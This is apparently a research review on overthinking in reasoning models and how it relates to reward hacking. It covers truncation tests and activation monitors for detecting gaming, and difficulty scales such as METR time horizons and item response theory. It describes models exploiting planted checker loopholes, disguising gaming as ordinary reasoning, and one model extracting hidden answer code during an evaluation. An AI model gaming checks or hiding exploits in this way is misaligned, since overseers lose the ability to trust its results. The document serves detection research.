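Post-solution compute is the reasoning a model does after it first reaches a correct answer. A developer can measure it on a single answer at any stage of training, whereas the honest success rate is one figure for a whole prompt. It measures excess effort within an answer, which is different from continued training on prompts the model has already mastered. Researchers call this extra reasoning overthinking and mostly study it as a waste of time and money. If overthinking also indicates slack, and slack leads to gaming, models should game more where they overthink more.

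### Four measures of overthinking

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a trace, before it answers. Measures of overthinking differ in how they define where the useful part of the trace ends.

*PREMISE* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2025) defines the outcome efficiency of a correct trace as the length of the shortest correct trace the model could have written for the same question, divided by the number of tokens the model used. *ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a trace into solution attempts and counts the tokens after the first correct one. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) counts the tokens after the model has reached the answer it will finally give, whether or not that answer is right.

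Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) present the most elaborate measure in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They cut a reasoning trace off after each step, roughly every 256 tokens, and have the model answer 16 times from each shortened trace. The overthinking ratio is the share of the trace's tokens that come after the earliest cut with the highest accuracy.

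These can differ widely, as in an invented trace of 1,000 tokens on a problem whose answer is 48. The model finishes a first attempt at token 300 and gets 48. It then tries another method, gets 52 at token 700, spends the remaining tokens defending that result and answers 52. If the model is cut off at token 200, before it has written any result, it answers 48 in 15 of 16 tries, more often than at any other cutoff.

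| Measure | Calculation for this trace | Excess | If no attempt or cut ever gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome efficiency | None, because the trace ends with a wrong answer | Undefined | Undefined |
| Tokens after the first correct attempt | (1,000 − 300)/1,000 | 70% | Undefined |
| Tokens after first reaching the final answer | (1,000 − 700)/1,000 | 30% | Any value |
| Overthinking ratio | (1,000 − 200)/1,000 | 80% | 100% |

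If the model had returned to 48 at the end, outcome efficiency would apply. If the shortest correct trace were 250 tokens, outcome efficiency would be 25%, and the other 75% of the trace would be excess.

The 100% in the last column is a problem for measuring slack. When a model never answers correctly, every cut has zero accuracy, so the overthinking ratio uses the earliest one, before any reasoning. All the reasoning then counts as excess, although the model had no capacity to spare. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite convention in a similar measure and treats an unsolved trace as having no excess.

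### How much reasoning comes after the answer

Overthinking is common by any of these measures. Min and colleagues found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens in five reasoning models came after the model had reached its final answer. Guan and colleagues reported an average overthinking ratio of 64.3% for six models on maths, science and programming questions, ranging from 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The two studies use different definitions, so the gap between their figures doesn't mean one set of models wastes more.

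None of these studies tested a current frontier model. Guan and colleagues tested open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the main experiments in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* used models of similar size. Yu and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

The overthinking ratio is probably too high, for two reasons. First, Guan and colleagues took 16 answers at each cut, and the ratio was still falling as they went from 12 to 16. With 4 answers, it was 74.7%. Second, the ratio can include traces that never give a right answer. About a third of traces on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, ended in a wrong answer. If none of those traces gave a right answer at any cut, they would account for 33 of the 57 percentage points in the AIME ratio.

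The ratio also differs by an average of 20 percentage points between two traces by the same model on the same question, so a developer would need many samples to estimate post-solution compute for a prompt. Reasoning length depends on the instructions too. A prompt that asked for efficient reasoning cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on grade-school maths problems from 1,023 tokens to 218, with accuracy at 95% instead of 94%, but it raised o1's from 249 tokens to 1,012. Some of the apparent spare capacity is therefore default behaviour that a prompt can change.

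### Traces that move from right to wrong

Extra reasoning can harm a model's answer even when the model isn't exploiting anything. Caldarella and colleagues distinguish verbose overthinking, where the model keeps its correct answer, from harmful overthinking, where it reaches a correct answer but ends with a wrong one. They tested models on questions about images. After each step of a reasoning trace, they added a sentence announcing that the model had suddenly found the answer, which made it give one.

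On MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, between 6.6% and 14.2% of traces went from right to wrong, depending on the model. On AI2D, which uses science diagrams, the range was 3.9% to 7.8%. Stopping every trace at its first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points, averaged over models and benchmarks. Caldarella and colleagues examined 4,842 of the traces that went from right to wrong and attributed most of the errors to faulty logic or misreading the image, and few to arithmetic. They report the same pattern in language-only models.

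Some of these first correct answers must be lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among four options at each of ten steps would pick the right one at least once 94% of the time, but would end on it only 25% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most in multiple-choice questions, yet the harmful rate was 11% on those and 24% on questions without options. This is a good argument against luck as the main cause, but it would be stronger if the traces for both kinds of question were equally long, since a longer trace gives the model more chances to reach the right answer and then abandon it.

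Guan and colleagues find a similar loss in text-only tasks. On average, accuracy at the end of a trace was 9.03 percentage points below its highest measured value. But picking the highest of many noisy measurements creates an apparent loss even if true accuracy never changes. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at each of 20 cuts, with 16 answers per cut, the highest measured accuracy would average about 73%, so the model would seem to lose 23 points by continuing. The bias is much smaller when a model is nearly always right, so part of the difference between benchmarks may come from the method.

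Harmful overthinking is not evidence of gaming, because a trace that moves from right to wrong normally loses the reward as well. These losses resemble the fall in gold reward under heavy optimization in that more effort leads to a worse result, but here the model isn't raising a proxy.

### Whether a model knows that it has finished

All these measures except the count from the final answer rely on the correct answer to determine when the task is solved. The model doesn't have that answer, so when it can't be sure of its result, checking is part of solving the task.

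Suppose a model's first attempt is right 80% of the time. It then spends 500 tokens on a check that corrects 60% of its wrong answers but makes 5% of its right answers wrong. Accuracy rises to 88% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88). Yet in 80% of traces, the check comes after a correct answer and so counts as overthinking. Removing it would save tokens but lower accuracy by 8 points. Post-solution compute therefore overstates slack whenever the model is uncertain, by an amount that depends on how well the model can verify its own work.

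Min and colleagues tested an existing method that ends the reasoning as soon as consecutive trial answers agree. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, it removed 90.9% of the tokens, but average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 23.2%. Their own method also waits until the reasoning starts to repeat itself and the model is confident in its trial answer. It removed an average of 26.2% of tokens across five models while preserving accuracy. That is well below the 41% to 52% of tokens that came after the final answer, which suggests that a good part of the apparent excess is hard to identify while the model is still reasoning.

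Guan and colleagues calculate that if someone who knew the correct answers chose the best place to stop each trace, 14.2% of the tokens would be enough to match the accuracy of full reasoning. That choice relies on the same noisy measurements, so this estimate is probably optimistic too. The amount of reasoning a task requires in hindsight can be several times smaller than the amount a model needs to be confident.

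Models' internal activations carry some information about whether they have already solved the task. *ROM* describes a simple classifier trained on the activations of Qwen3-8B to distinguish the tokens just before the end of the first correct solution from those just after it. The classifier was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for one that used only the text. It also scored correct solutions higher than incorrect ones in about 89% of comparisons, even though both kinds end with similar phrases. A larger detector based on this signal shortened responses by 45% on average and matched or improved accuracy in 22 of 25 model-benchmark combinations.

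So, much of the reasoning these models produce after reaching a solution seems unnecessary. But checking can still be useful, since the signal ranks correct endings above incorrect ones only 89% of the time. The activations may also contain information that doesn't affect whether the model stops.

*DyCon* (2026) offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Tu, Li and colleagues asked models to rate the remaining difficulty of hard maths problems after each reasoning step, from "almost solved" to "missing key insight", and the ratings tended to fall as the trace went on. A linear model could also predict from the activations how many reasoning tokens remained, but that count includes any overthinking, so the prediction shows when a model will stop rather than when it has solved the problem.

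### Overthinking on easy and hard tasks

Slack should be larger on easier tasks. Whether post-solution compute follows this pattern depends on whether it is measured as a share of the trace or in tokens. The table gives averages over the six models Guan and colleagues tested. The token counts in the fourth column are approximate because they are the average trace length multiplied by the average ratio.

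| Benchmark | Accuracy with full reasoning | Overthinking ratio | Tokens after the most accurate cut | Apparent accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 94.6% | 78.8% | 2,900 | 1.8 points |
| AIME (competition maths) | 67.2% | 57.2% | 7,500 | 4.9 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 63.2% | 61.4% | 3,500 | 17.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.1% | 59.9% | 6,400 | 12.4 points |

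The share of tokens spent after the most accurate cut is highest on MATH500, the easiest benchmark, as the slack hypothesis would suggest. This holds for five of the six models. But traces on AIME are more than three times as long, so the models spend more tokens after that cut on AIME than on MATH500. Slack measured in tokens would therefore be greater on AIME.

The savings in *ROM* show a similar split. With Qwen3-8B, the detector removed 68% of the tokens (about 1,300) on GSM8K, which the model nearly always solves, and 34% (about 2,100) on AIME problems from 2025, which it answered correctly 27% of the time. Accuracy did not fall on either, so these figures estimate unnecessary reasoning better than the overthinking ratio does, although a limit of 8,192 tokens cut some of the longest traces short.

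Measured as a share of compute, overthinking behaves roughly like slack. A high share of post-solution compute suggests that a task is easy, but the agents' hack rates rose on harder tasks, so the share matches poorly with their hacking. This comparison is indirect, because the studies used different models and tasks, and researchers did not offer the models an exploit in the overthinking experiments.

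The timing also differs. An agent that looks for the official fix after an honest attempt stalls, as Gui's usually did, hacks before it has solved the task, when its post-solution compute is still zero.

### The truncation test for gaming

If an exploit is easier than the task, a model that uses it should need less reasoning to earn the reward. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems, with and without a planted loophole. In one maths version, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. In one programming version, the prompt contained a solution, and in another, the checker accepted any program containing the word "else".

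The models' traces often hid the gaming. With the disguised answer, a trace could look like an ordinary attempt in which a mistake happened to lead to the right number. With the faulty checker, a model would reason normally, then put a minus sign in front of its result. Trace length doesn't reveal gaming in such cases, because a model can write a long justification for an answer it already has.

The test, called TRACE, works in four steps:

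1. Cut the model's trace off at several points, such as after 10%, 20% and 30% of its length.
2. At each point, make the model answer immediately, and repeat this several times.
3. Score the answers with the proxy, including its loophole, and take the average.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the trace the model has used, and calculate the area under the curve.

The score is about 0.9 for a model that can earn full reward from the first 10% of its trace onward, and close to zero for one that needs nearly the whole trace. The team treats an answer as a hack if it scores above the average for the model before reinforcement learning, which they assume does not cheat.

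The team identified hacks by replacing the planted answer with a wrong one, or removing the loophole from the checker, and seeing which answers then failed. They compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the traces for signs of cheating, and scored both by F1, which is 1 for a detector that finds every hack and raises no false alarms. In one maths comparison with the disguised answer, TRACE came close to 1.0 while the language model levelled off at about 0.7. In the corresponding programming comparison, TRACE scored 0.6 and the language model stayed below 0.1.

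For a 3-billion-parameter model on the maths problems, KL divergence and trace length rose in much the same way with and without the loophole, while the TRACE score rose sharply only in the model that had begun to hack. The two runs used nearly the same problems, so the required divergence should also have been similar. Subtracting it from the measured divergence would therefore have given similar slack for the model that cheated and the one that didn't.

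### Low effort and excess effort on the same curve

Wang, Joshi and colleagues describe their signal as unusually low effort, but the test can also be read as a measure of compute spent after solving the task. If early answers always fail and later ones always pass, the area under the curve equals the share of the trace after the point where the model could first have earned the reward. A score of 0.9 would then mean that 90% of the reasoning came after that point.

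The cheating model finishes early and then overthinks if the proxy decides when the task is solved, but it has no post-solution compute under the gold reward because it never solves the problem. The finding therefore supports the view that models take an exploit because it is the easier route, and it does not support the slack hypothesis.

Ordinary overthinking can also look like cheating. An honest model that could have answered correctly after 36% of its trace would score 0.64. The models that Guan and colleagues tested gave the right answer with no reasoning 69% of the time on MATH500, compared with 13% on AIME, so a threshold that works on AIME could produce many false alarms on MATH500. The comparison with the starting model corrects for this only if honest training doesn't teach the model to find answers sooner. The score stayed flat in the maths run without a loophole, but a longer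 run that made the model much better at the task might raise it.

The test also misses exploits that take as much reasoning as the task itself, and it only works when there is a reasoning trace to truncate. In one programming run with the "else" loophole, the smallest model stopped reasoning before it answered, so the team had to exclude it.

### More reasoning and signs of hacking

By contrast, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, found that asking a model to reason can strengthen activity associated with hacking. They fine-tuned versions of Llama, Falcon and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on data in which 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the examples exploited a weak grading rule. They then trained a monitor to tell the activations of the 0% version from those of the 100% version. The monitor scores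 an answer by averaging, over tokens and layers, the probability that the activations come from the 100% version.

The team compared direct answers with answers that followed 64 to 512 tokens of reasoning. Reasoning raised the monitor's score for the Llama and Falcon models trained on 5% or 10% hacks, but the change was smaller or negative for Qwen. Scores changed little for models trained on 50% or 90% hacks because they were already high, and reasoning did not raise the scores of models trained without hacks. Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that more reasoning can amplify an existing tendency to hack but doesn't create one.

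This gives some support to the idea that extra compute makes gaming worse, but it has little to do with slack. The score measures internal activity, which can rise while the model's behaviour stays the same. The team averaged the score over the reasoning tokens when the model reasoned and over the answer when it didn't, so part of the change could reflect the difference between the two kinds of text. They also didn't record when a model had solved its task, so the extra reasoning may have been needed to solve it.

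The timing of the signal does not suggest that reasoning after a solution caused it. If it did, the score should rise toward the end of the trace in the models that reasoning affected most. In Llama, where the effect was among the strongest, the score was highest early on and then declined. It rose late in Qwen, which showed the weakest effect. Only the Falcon models trained on few hacks showed both a late rise and a clear increase.

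### Measuring both in the same runs

Among these studies, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* comes closest to measuring gaming together with the compute a model uses after solving a task. It records gaming and reasoning effort in the same runs, but it doesn't measure how much reasoning follows an honest solution.

Its planted loopholes would make that possible. A researcher could have the starting model attempt each problem without the loophole, apply the truncation test with the gold reward, and record how much of each trace came after the model could answer correctly. The researcher would then train the model on the same problems with the loophole and see which ones it learns to game. The slack hypothesis predicts more gaming on problems where much of the honest trace was unnecessary, while the difficulty view predicts more on problems where the model needed its whole trace or never found the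 answer. The loophole would have to work the same way on every problem, as the checker that accepts any negative number does, so that it is equally available on all of them.

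## How to put task difficulty on a common scale

Comparing slack across tasks requires a difficulty scale that converts into nats, because the amount of optimization a task needs depends on the model's starting success rate. If the target is 90% success, 2 nats of optimization leave 1.62 nats of slack when the model starts at 49%, but fall 1.82 nats short when it starts at 1%.

These figures measure difficulty relative to one model. A problem that a small model solves once in a hundred attempts may be routine for a large one. Slack depends on this relative difficulty, because the required divergence depends on the reference policy's success rate. But a researcher may still want a measure that depends only on the task, such as the time a skilled person needs for it. This would help, for example, when successes are too rare to count or when comparing several models.

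| Scale | Definition | Unit | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | The reference policy's honest success rate p, or −ln p | Probability, or nats | Rank tasks the model never solves, or carry over to other models |
| Attempts needed (pass@k) | The chance of at least one success in k attempts | Probability, or number of attempts | Add anything to p for a single task |
| Item response difficulty | The ability at which a model succeeds half the time | Arbitrary units of ability | Place tasks that every model solves or none does |
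| Human time | How long a skilled person takes | Minutes or hours | Allow for tasks that are easy for people but hard for models |
| Steps | The number of actions in an honest solution | Steps or tool calls | Show how hard each step is |

### Success rates and repeated attempts

The negative logarithm of the success rate needs no conversion, since −ln p is the divergence required for certain success. Pass@k carries the same information for a single task. If attempts are independent, then

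pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

and the average number of attempts up to the first success is 1/p. A model with a 20% success rate needs five attempts on average, and ln 5 is 1.61 nats, the same as −ln 0.20.

When a researcher averages over tasks, pass@k reflects how much difficulty varies between them, which the average success rate does not show. If a model solves each of two tasks 20% of the time, its average pass@10 is 89%. If it solves one 39% of the time and the other 1%, its average success rate is still 20%, but its average pass@10 is 54%.

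This spread is large in practice. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks, most of which each system had attempted several times. A standard model predicts success from how long the task takes a person and treats repeated runs as independent. The model implied that all of a system's runs on a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time.

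A predicted success rate of 50% may describe a mixture of tasks that the system almost always solves and tasks that it almost never solves. In the extreme case, it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Eight attempts per task would then solve only half of the tasks, whereas they would solve 99.6% if each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success. The required divergence would be zero on half the tasks and infinite on the rest, instead of 0.69 nats on every task.

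### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of the student. Applied to AI, its two-parameter form is

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, meaning how sharply success depends on ability. Researchers estimate all three from a table of which models solved which tasks. The divergence required to guarantee success is then ln(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

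If a is 1, a model whose ability is 3 units below the difficulty succeeds 4.7% of the time and requires 3.05 nats, while a model 3 units above it succeeds 95.3% of the time and requires 0.05 nats. When a task is far beyond a model's ability, each further unit of difficulty adds nearly 1 nat, but making an easy task easier barely reduces the requirement. The requirement also depends on discrimination. At 3 units below the difficulty, it is 1.70 nats if a is 0.5 and 6.00 nats if a is 2, so calculating slack requires a as well as b.

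*CWE-bench* (2026) fits a simpler version, with the same discrimination for every task, to AI agents' results on 250 security tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted success rates for three tiers of agent are 77%, 61% and 42%, or 0.26, 0.49 and 0.87 nats. The difficulty of 66 tasks exceeds the strongest agent's ability.

A difficulty of 2 in one study can't be compared with a difficulty of 2 in another unless something links them, such as a shared set of tasks, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty in a fit leaves its predictions unchanged. The method also has trouble with tasks that no model solves, and these tasks matter most to the view that difficulty causes gaming. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) left them out of its analysis of a cybersecurity benchmark because their difficulty estimates would have been unreliable.

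Fitted difficulty can also reflect things other than the work a task requires. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) lists feasibility, the strictness of the grading, familiarity and noise. Two tasks that require the same work can get different fitted difficulties because one has a stricter checker.

The practical obstacle is missing data. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) notes that many major agent benchmarks don't publish results for individual tasks. But incomplete results may be enough. Liu and colleagues had results for only 51% of their model-task pairs, and when they discarded 70% of those results, the new difficulty estimates still had a correlation of 0.94 with the originals.

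### Human time and METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, maintains the best-known scale based on human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon doesn't measure how long the system itself can work.

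METR has each system attempt each task several times, typically eight, and fits the curve

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the system's horizon and β is the slope. This is an item response model in which log t replaces the fitted difficulty and log h is the ability. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on its software and research tasks is about 0.6 per doubling of human time, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. With that slope, a system with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Certain success would require 0.26 nats at 15 minutes and 1.46 nats at four hours.

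For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, or uses an estimate if there are no reliable times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that these figures probably overstate how long an expert would take, because the people METR timed had less context than professionals have in their own jobs.

The scale is weakest for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The expanded set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. In March, METR (2026) reported that no task was longer than 30 hours and that about 80% of its estimated times were within a factor of four of the true time. With a slope of 0.6, a fourfold error shifts the required divergence by up to 1.2 nats.

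A horizon also depends on results from tasks of very different lengths, because one curve is fitted to all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the fitted curve became steeper, which lowered the horizon to 9 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with the time a task takes people, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a task that takes people longer does not necessarily require more optimization.

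### Counting the steps in a solution

The number of steps in an honest solution is easy to understand, and it allows comparisons such as the one between the standard and hard variants in the Reward Hacking Benchmark. If a model completes each step with the same probability r, and a single mistake ruins the attempt, its success rate over n steps is rⁿ. The required divergence is −n ln r, which is proportional to the number of steps.

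At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step task requires 1.0 nats and a 1,000-step task requires 10.1. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, making a 1.0-nat task ten times longer in human time would raise the requirement only to 2.6 nats. The two scales can therefore roughly agree on short tasks but imply very different amounts of slack on long ones.

The calculation fails if a model can notice and repair its mistakes, or if one step is much harder than the rest. The step count also depends on the tools, since a single command can replace a hundred manual edits. The count has to come from successful, honest solutions, because a failing agent can take many steps on a task with a short solution.

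### How cheating changes the scale

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

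METR's standard method counts these attempts as failures. The table shows the horizon under that method and two alternatives. The last two columns are calculated from METR's curve for a task that takes a person 30 hours, assuming a slope of 0.6 in all three cases.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Divergence required for certain success | Slack if further training moves the model 1 nat |
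|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1.20 nats | −0.20 nats |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 0.39 nats | 0.61 nats |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Under 0.14 nats | Over 0.86 nats |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. This is a problem for measuring slack because the difficulty scale now depends on the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Counting cheating as success has the same effect as calculating headroom from the proxy, so gaming seems to occur where there is plenty of slack. Counting it as failure makes the gamed tasks look hard even when the model could have solved them honestly, so gaming seems to occur where slack is negative. The same runs can therefore support either the slack hypothesis or the difficulty view, depending on whether cheating counts as success.

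Discarding the gamed attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the most data from the tasks the model games most. In METR's case, it left no results for several informative long tasks.

Any scale that relies on a model's scored attempts will underestimate a task's difficulty if exploits count as successes. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 0.1% of attempts and exploits the checker in 1%. Its measured pass@100 is 67%, compared with 9.5% if only honest solutions count. Item response difficulty would likewise be too low for a task with an easy exploit. Human times and step counts avoid this problem if they come from honest solutions, but converting them into nats for a particular model still requires that model's success rates.

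Removing the exploit and measuring again is the best remedy. METR did something similar in its January update, changing or dropping some tasks partly because they were easy to hack. The resulting horizon is a better measure of ability, but it may not apply to training environments that still have exploits.

### Two scales that give opposite answers

Even without cheating, the choice of scale can reverse a comparison. In a 2025 study, METR put software horizons at around 100 minutes and estimated that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a desktop program, were 40 to 100 times shorter. Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use. It is trained on a software task that takes a person 30 minutes and a computer-use task that takes 5. Training moves the model 1 nat on each task, and the target is certain success.

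A researcher who uses human time as a common scale, with the software horizon for both tasks, would calculate the requirements in the second column of the table. The next column uses the model's success rate in each domain, 74% for the software task and 31% for the computer-use task. (Both columns assume a slope of 0.6. METR made the same assumption for computer use because it had only overall scores.)

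| Task | Required, by human time | Required, by success rate | Slack, by human time | Slack, by success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 30 minutes | 0.30 nats | 0.30 nats | 0.70 nats | 0.70 nats |
| Computer use, 5 minutes | 0.07 nats | 1.17 nats | 0.93 nats | −0.17 nats |

The computer-use task has 0.23 nats more slack than the software task if we measure difficulty by human time, but 0.86 nats less if we measure it by the model's success rate. If the model games the computer-use task more often, the result supports the slack hypothesis on the human-time scale and contradicts it on the success-rate scale. Success rate is the right choice here because the required divergence is defined by what this model can do.

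### How closely the scales agree

Human time and model-based difficulty agree well on METR's own tasks. Liu and colleagues fitted an item response model, and a linear fit to its difficulty estimates explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. But these tasks range from seconds to many hours, and a wide range makes a strong overall relationship easier to find. The relationship can be strong overall even though Nguyen and Fithian found it flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On the cybersecurity benchmark, the times that Liu and colleagues predicted from model performance explained 45% of the variation in people's recorded times.

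The relationship between human time and model success is much weaker for ordinary office work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to rate the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of an acceptable answer by only 0.27. Starting from a 60% success rate, that adds 0.12 nats to what is needed for certain success, whereas METR's slope would add 1.26. Errors in the reported times would flatten the relationship somewhat. But the slope also differed between types of job and was indistinguishable from zero in about half of them, so no single conversion from hours to nats would fit them all.

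Agents that operate a computer show a different mismatch. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) groups its tasks by how long a skilled user needs. Of the tasks that take over two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that take under 30 minutes. The paper attributes the difficulty of these short tasks to the demands of perceiving and interacting with the screen. Agents used more steps on tasks that take people longer, so human time was a better guide to the agents' effort than to their success.

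Human ratings of difficulty are no more reliable. In *RIDE* (2025), the rank correlation between human-rated difficulty and models' accuracy on maths problems was −0.52. Replacing average accuracy with item response difficulty, fitted to 35 models, gave a similar result, so the crudeness of average accuracy doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

Asking a language model to judge difficulty takes little effort but introduces errors of its own. *QuantumBench* (2025) had a version of GPT-5 rate physics questions on a five-point scale. Human experts put most of them at levels 2 and 3, while the model spread its ratings almost evenly over levels 2 to 4. Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long an expert would need for each cybersecurity task. Both models got the general order right but consistently overestimated the times.

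A model's activations may predict human ratings of difficulty better than they predict what models find hard. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) predicted difficulty from activations, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings of competition maths problems and 0.58 with model-based difficulty on grade-school problems. The two sets of problems differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

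### Choosing a scale

The best scale for calculating one model's slack on one task is −ln p, or the corresponding formula for a lower target, with p measured after removing known exploits. If success is rare, a researcher can keep sampling until several successes without exploits appear and report the number of attempts. For a whole set of tasks, pass@k over a range of k is more useful because it shows whether an average success rate hides a group of tasks that the model almost never solves.

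Item response theory works well for comparing many models on a shared set of tasks. It can also give a finite difficulty estimate for a task that one model has never solved, if other models have solved it. That estimate assumes the model has similar strengths to the others, so a few honest successes from the model itself would be better evidence.

Human time is most useful for choosing tasks before running a model, and for checking whether gaming has distorted a scale based on model results. It should be compared only within one domain, and its conversion into nats should be fitted to honest results from that domain. Step counts work best for comparing versions of the same task, where the tools and the kind of work stay fixed, and for estimating how many chances to cheat a longer version adds. A language model's difficulty ratings are good enough for a rough first sorting of tasks, but not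 for detecting a difference of a nat or two.

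## Whether the onset of gaming can be seen or predicted from training curves

To tell when gaming will begin in a training run, developers usually plot the reward, the KL divergence and the length of answers at each step, because even a careful measure of the task's difficulty can't show this. Whether these curves give any warning depends partly on which point one counts as the start of gaming.

### One run, several onsets

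In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems whose tests it could cheat. They date the onset of gaming to the first checkpoint at which at least 25% of answers are hacks for two evaluations in a row. Deng and colleagues instead use the first step at which hacks reach 50%. A team that wants to know when an exploit stops being a rare accident might choose 2%.

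In the Qwen run, the hack rate was about 25% at step 164 and 40% at step 180, and it levelled off near 65%. A simple S-shaped curve through these figures is

hack rate = 0.65 / (1 + exp(−0.059 × (step − 172)))

The table lists the training step at which this curve crosses each threshold. The last column compares that step with step 124, when a warning signal described later in this section crossed its own threshold.

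| Share of answers that are hacks | Step | How far ahead the warning came |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 113 | 11 steps too late |
| 5% | 130 | 6 steps |
| 25% | 164 | 40 steps |
| 50% | 193 | 69 steps |

The steps for 2%, 5% and 50% are estimates from the curve, but they show that the same signal can look like an early or a late warning, depending on the definition of onset.

A high threshold can also miss gaming altogether. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same study ended training with 48% hacks, so it would have no onset under the 50% rule. Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset for such runs, so a run that never reaches the threshold looks the same as one that reaches it at the last step.

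The two teams also define hacks differently, so their hack rates aren't directly comparable. Beigi and colleagues count a program as a hack if it passes at least 80% of the proxy tests and fewer than 10% of the gold tests, which excludes a program that passes half of the gold tests. Deng and colleagues include failed attempts to cheat, and even correct programs if the model supplied a weakened test with them.

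### Curves that can mislead

The most direct sign of gaming is a proxy score that keeps rising while a held-out measure flattens or falls. In the Qwen run, the gold pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the proxy pass rate climbed to 86%. The gold pass rate started falling about 60 steps before the 25% onset.

A held-out measure can reveal gaming only if it lacks the loophole. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice logic questions, where it could earn the reward by reaching the right option through faulty reasoning. By step 30, 78% of answers were hacks of this kind. Continuing training from an early checkpoint lowered test accuracy only from 45.6% to 44.3%, or three questions out of 230, because the test also accepted right answers reached through faulty reasoning.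 In their maths experiment, where the training prompts leaked the answer, the damage was obvious once they controlled for the leak. The model scored 68% with the leaked answers, but only 5.7% of its answers were correct without relying on them.

A jump in KL divergence is harder to interpret. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says it often signals either reward hacking or unstable training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, objects that KL divergence treats all changes in behaviour alike. Gaming can also begin without a visible jump. If an exploit starts in 0.1% of answers, raising its frequency to 2% requires only 0.04 nats of KL divergence and raising it to 25% requires 1.2 nats, while harmless drift over a long answer can amount to 10 nats.

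*What Broke & Why* also recommends watching entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices of next token are. It treats a steady slide from about 0.4 to below 0.05 as a warning that the model will soon give nearly the same answer every time. According to the guide, most failed runs show signs like this 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. But gaming need not break the reward curve at all, because a successful exploit earns reward. Entropy can also fall because a model has learned to solve the task reliably. The spread of rewards is also ambiguous, since it shrinks to zero when every answer passes, whether by solving the task or by gaming it.

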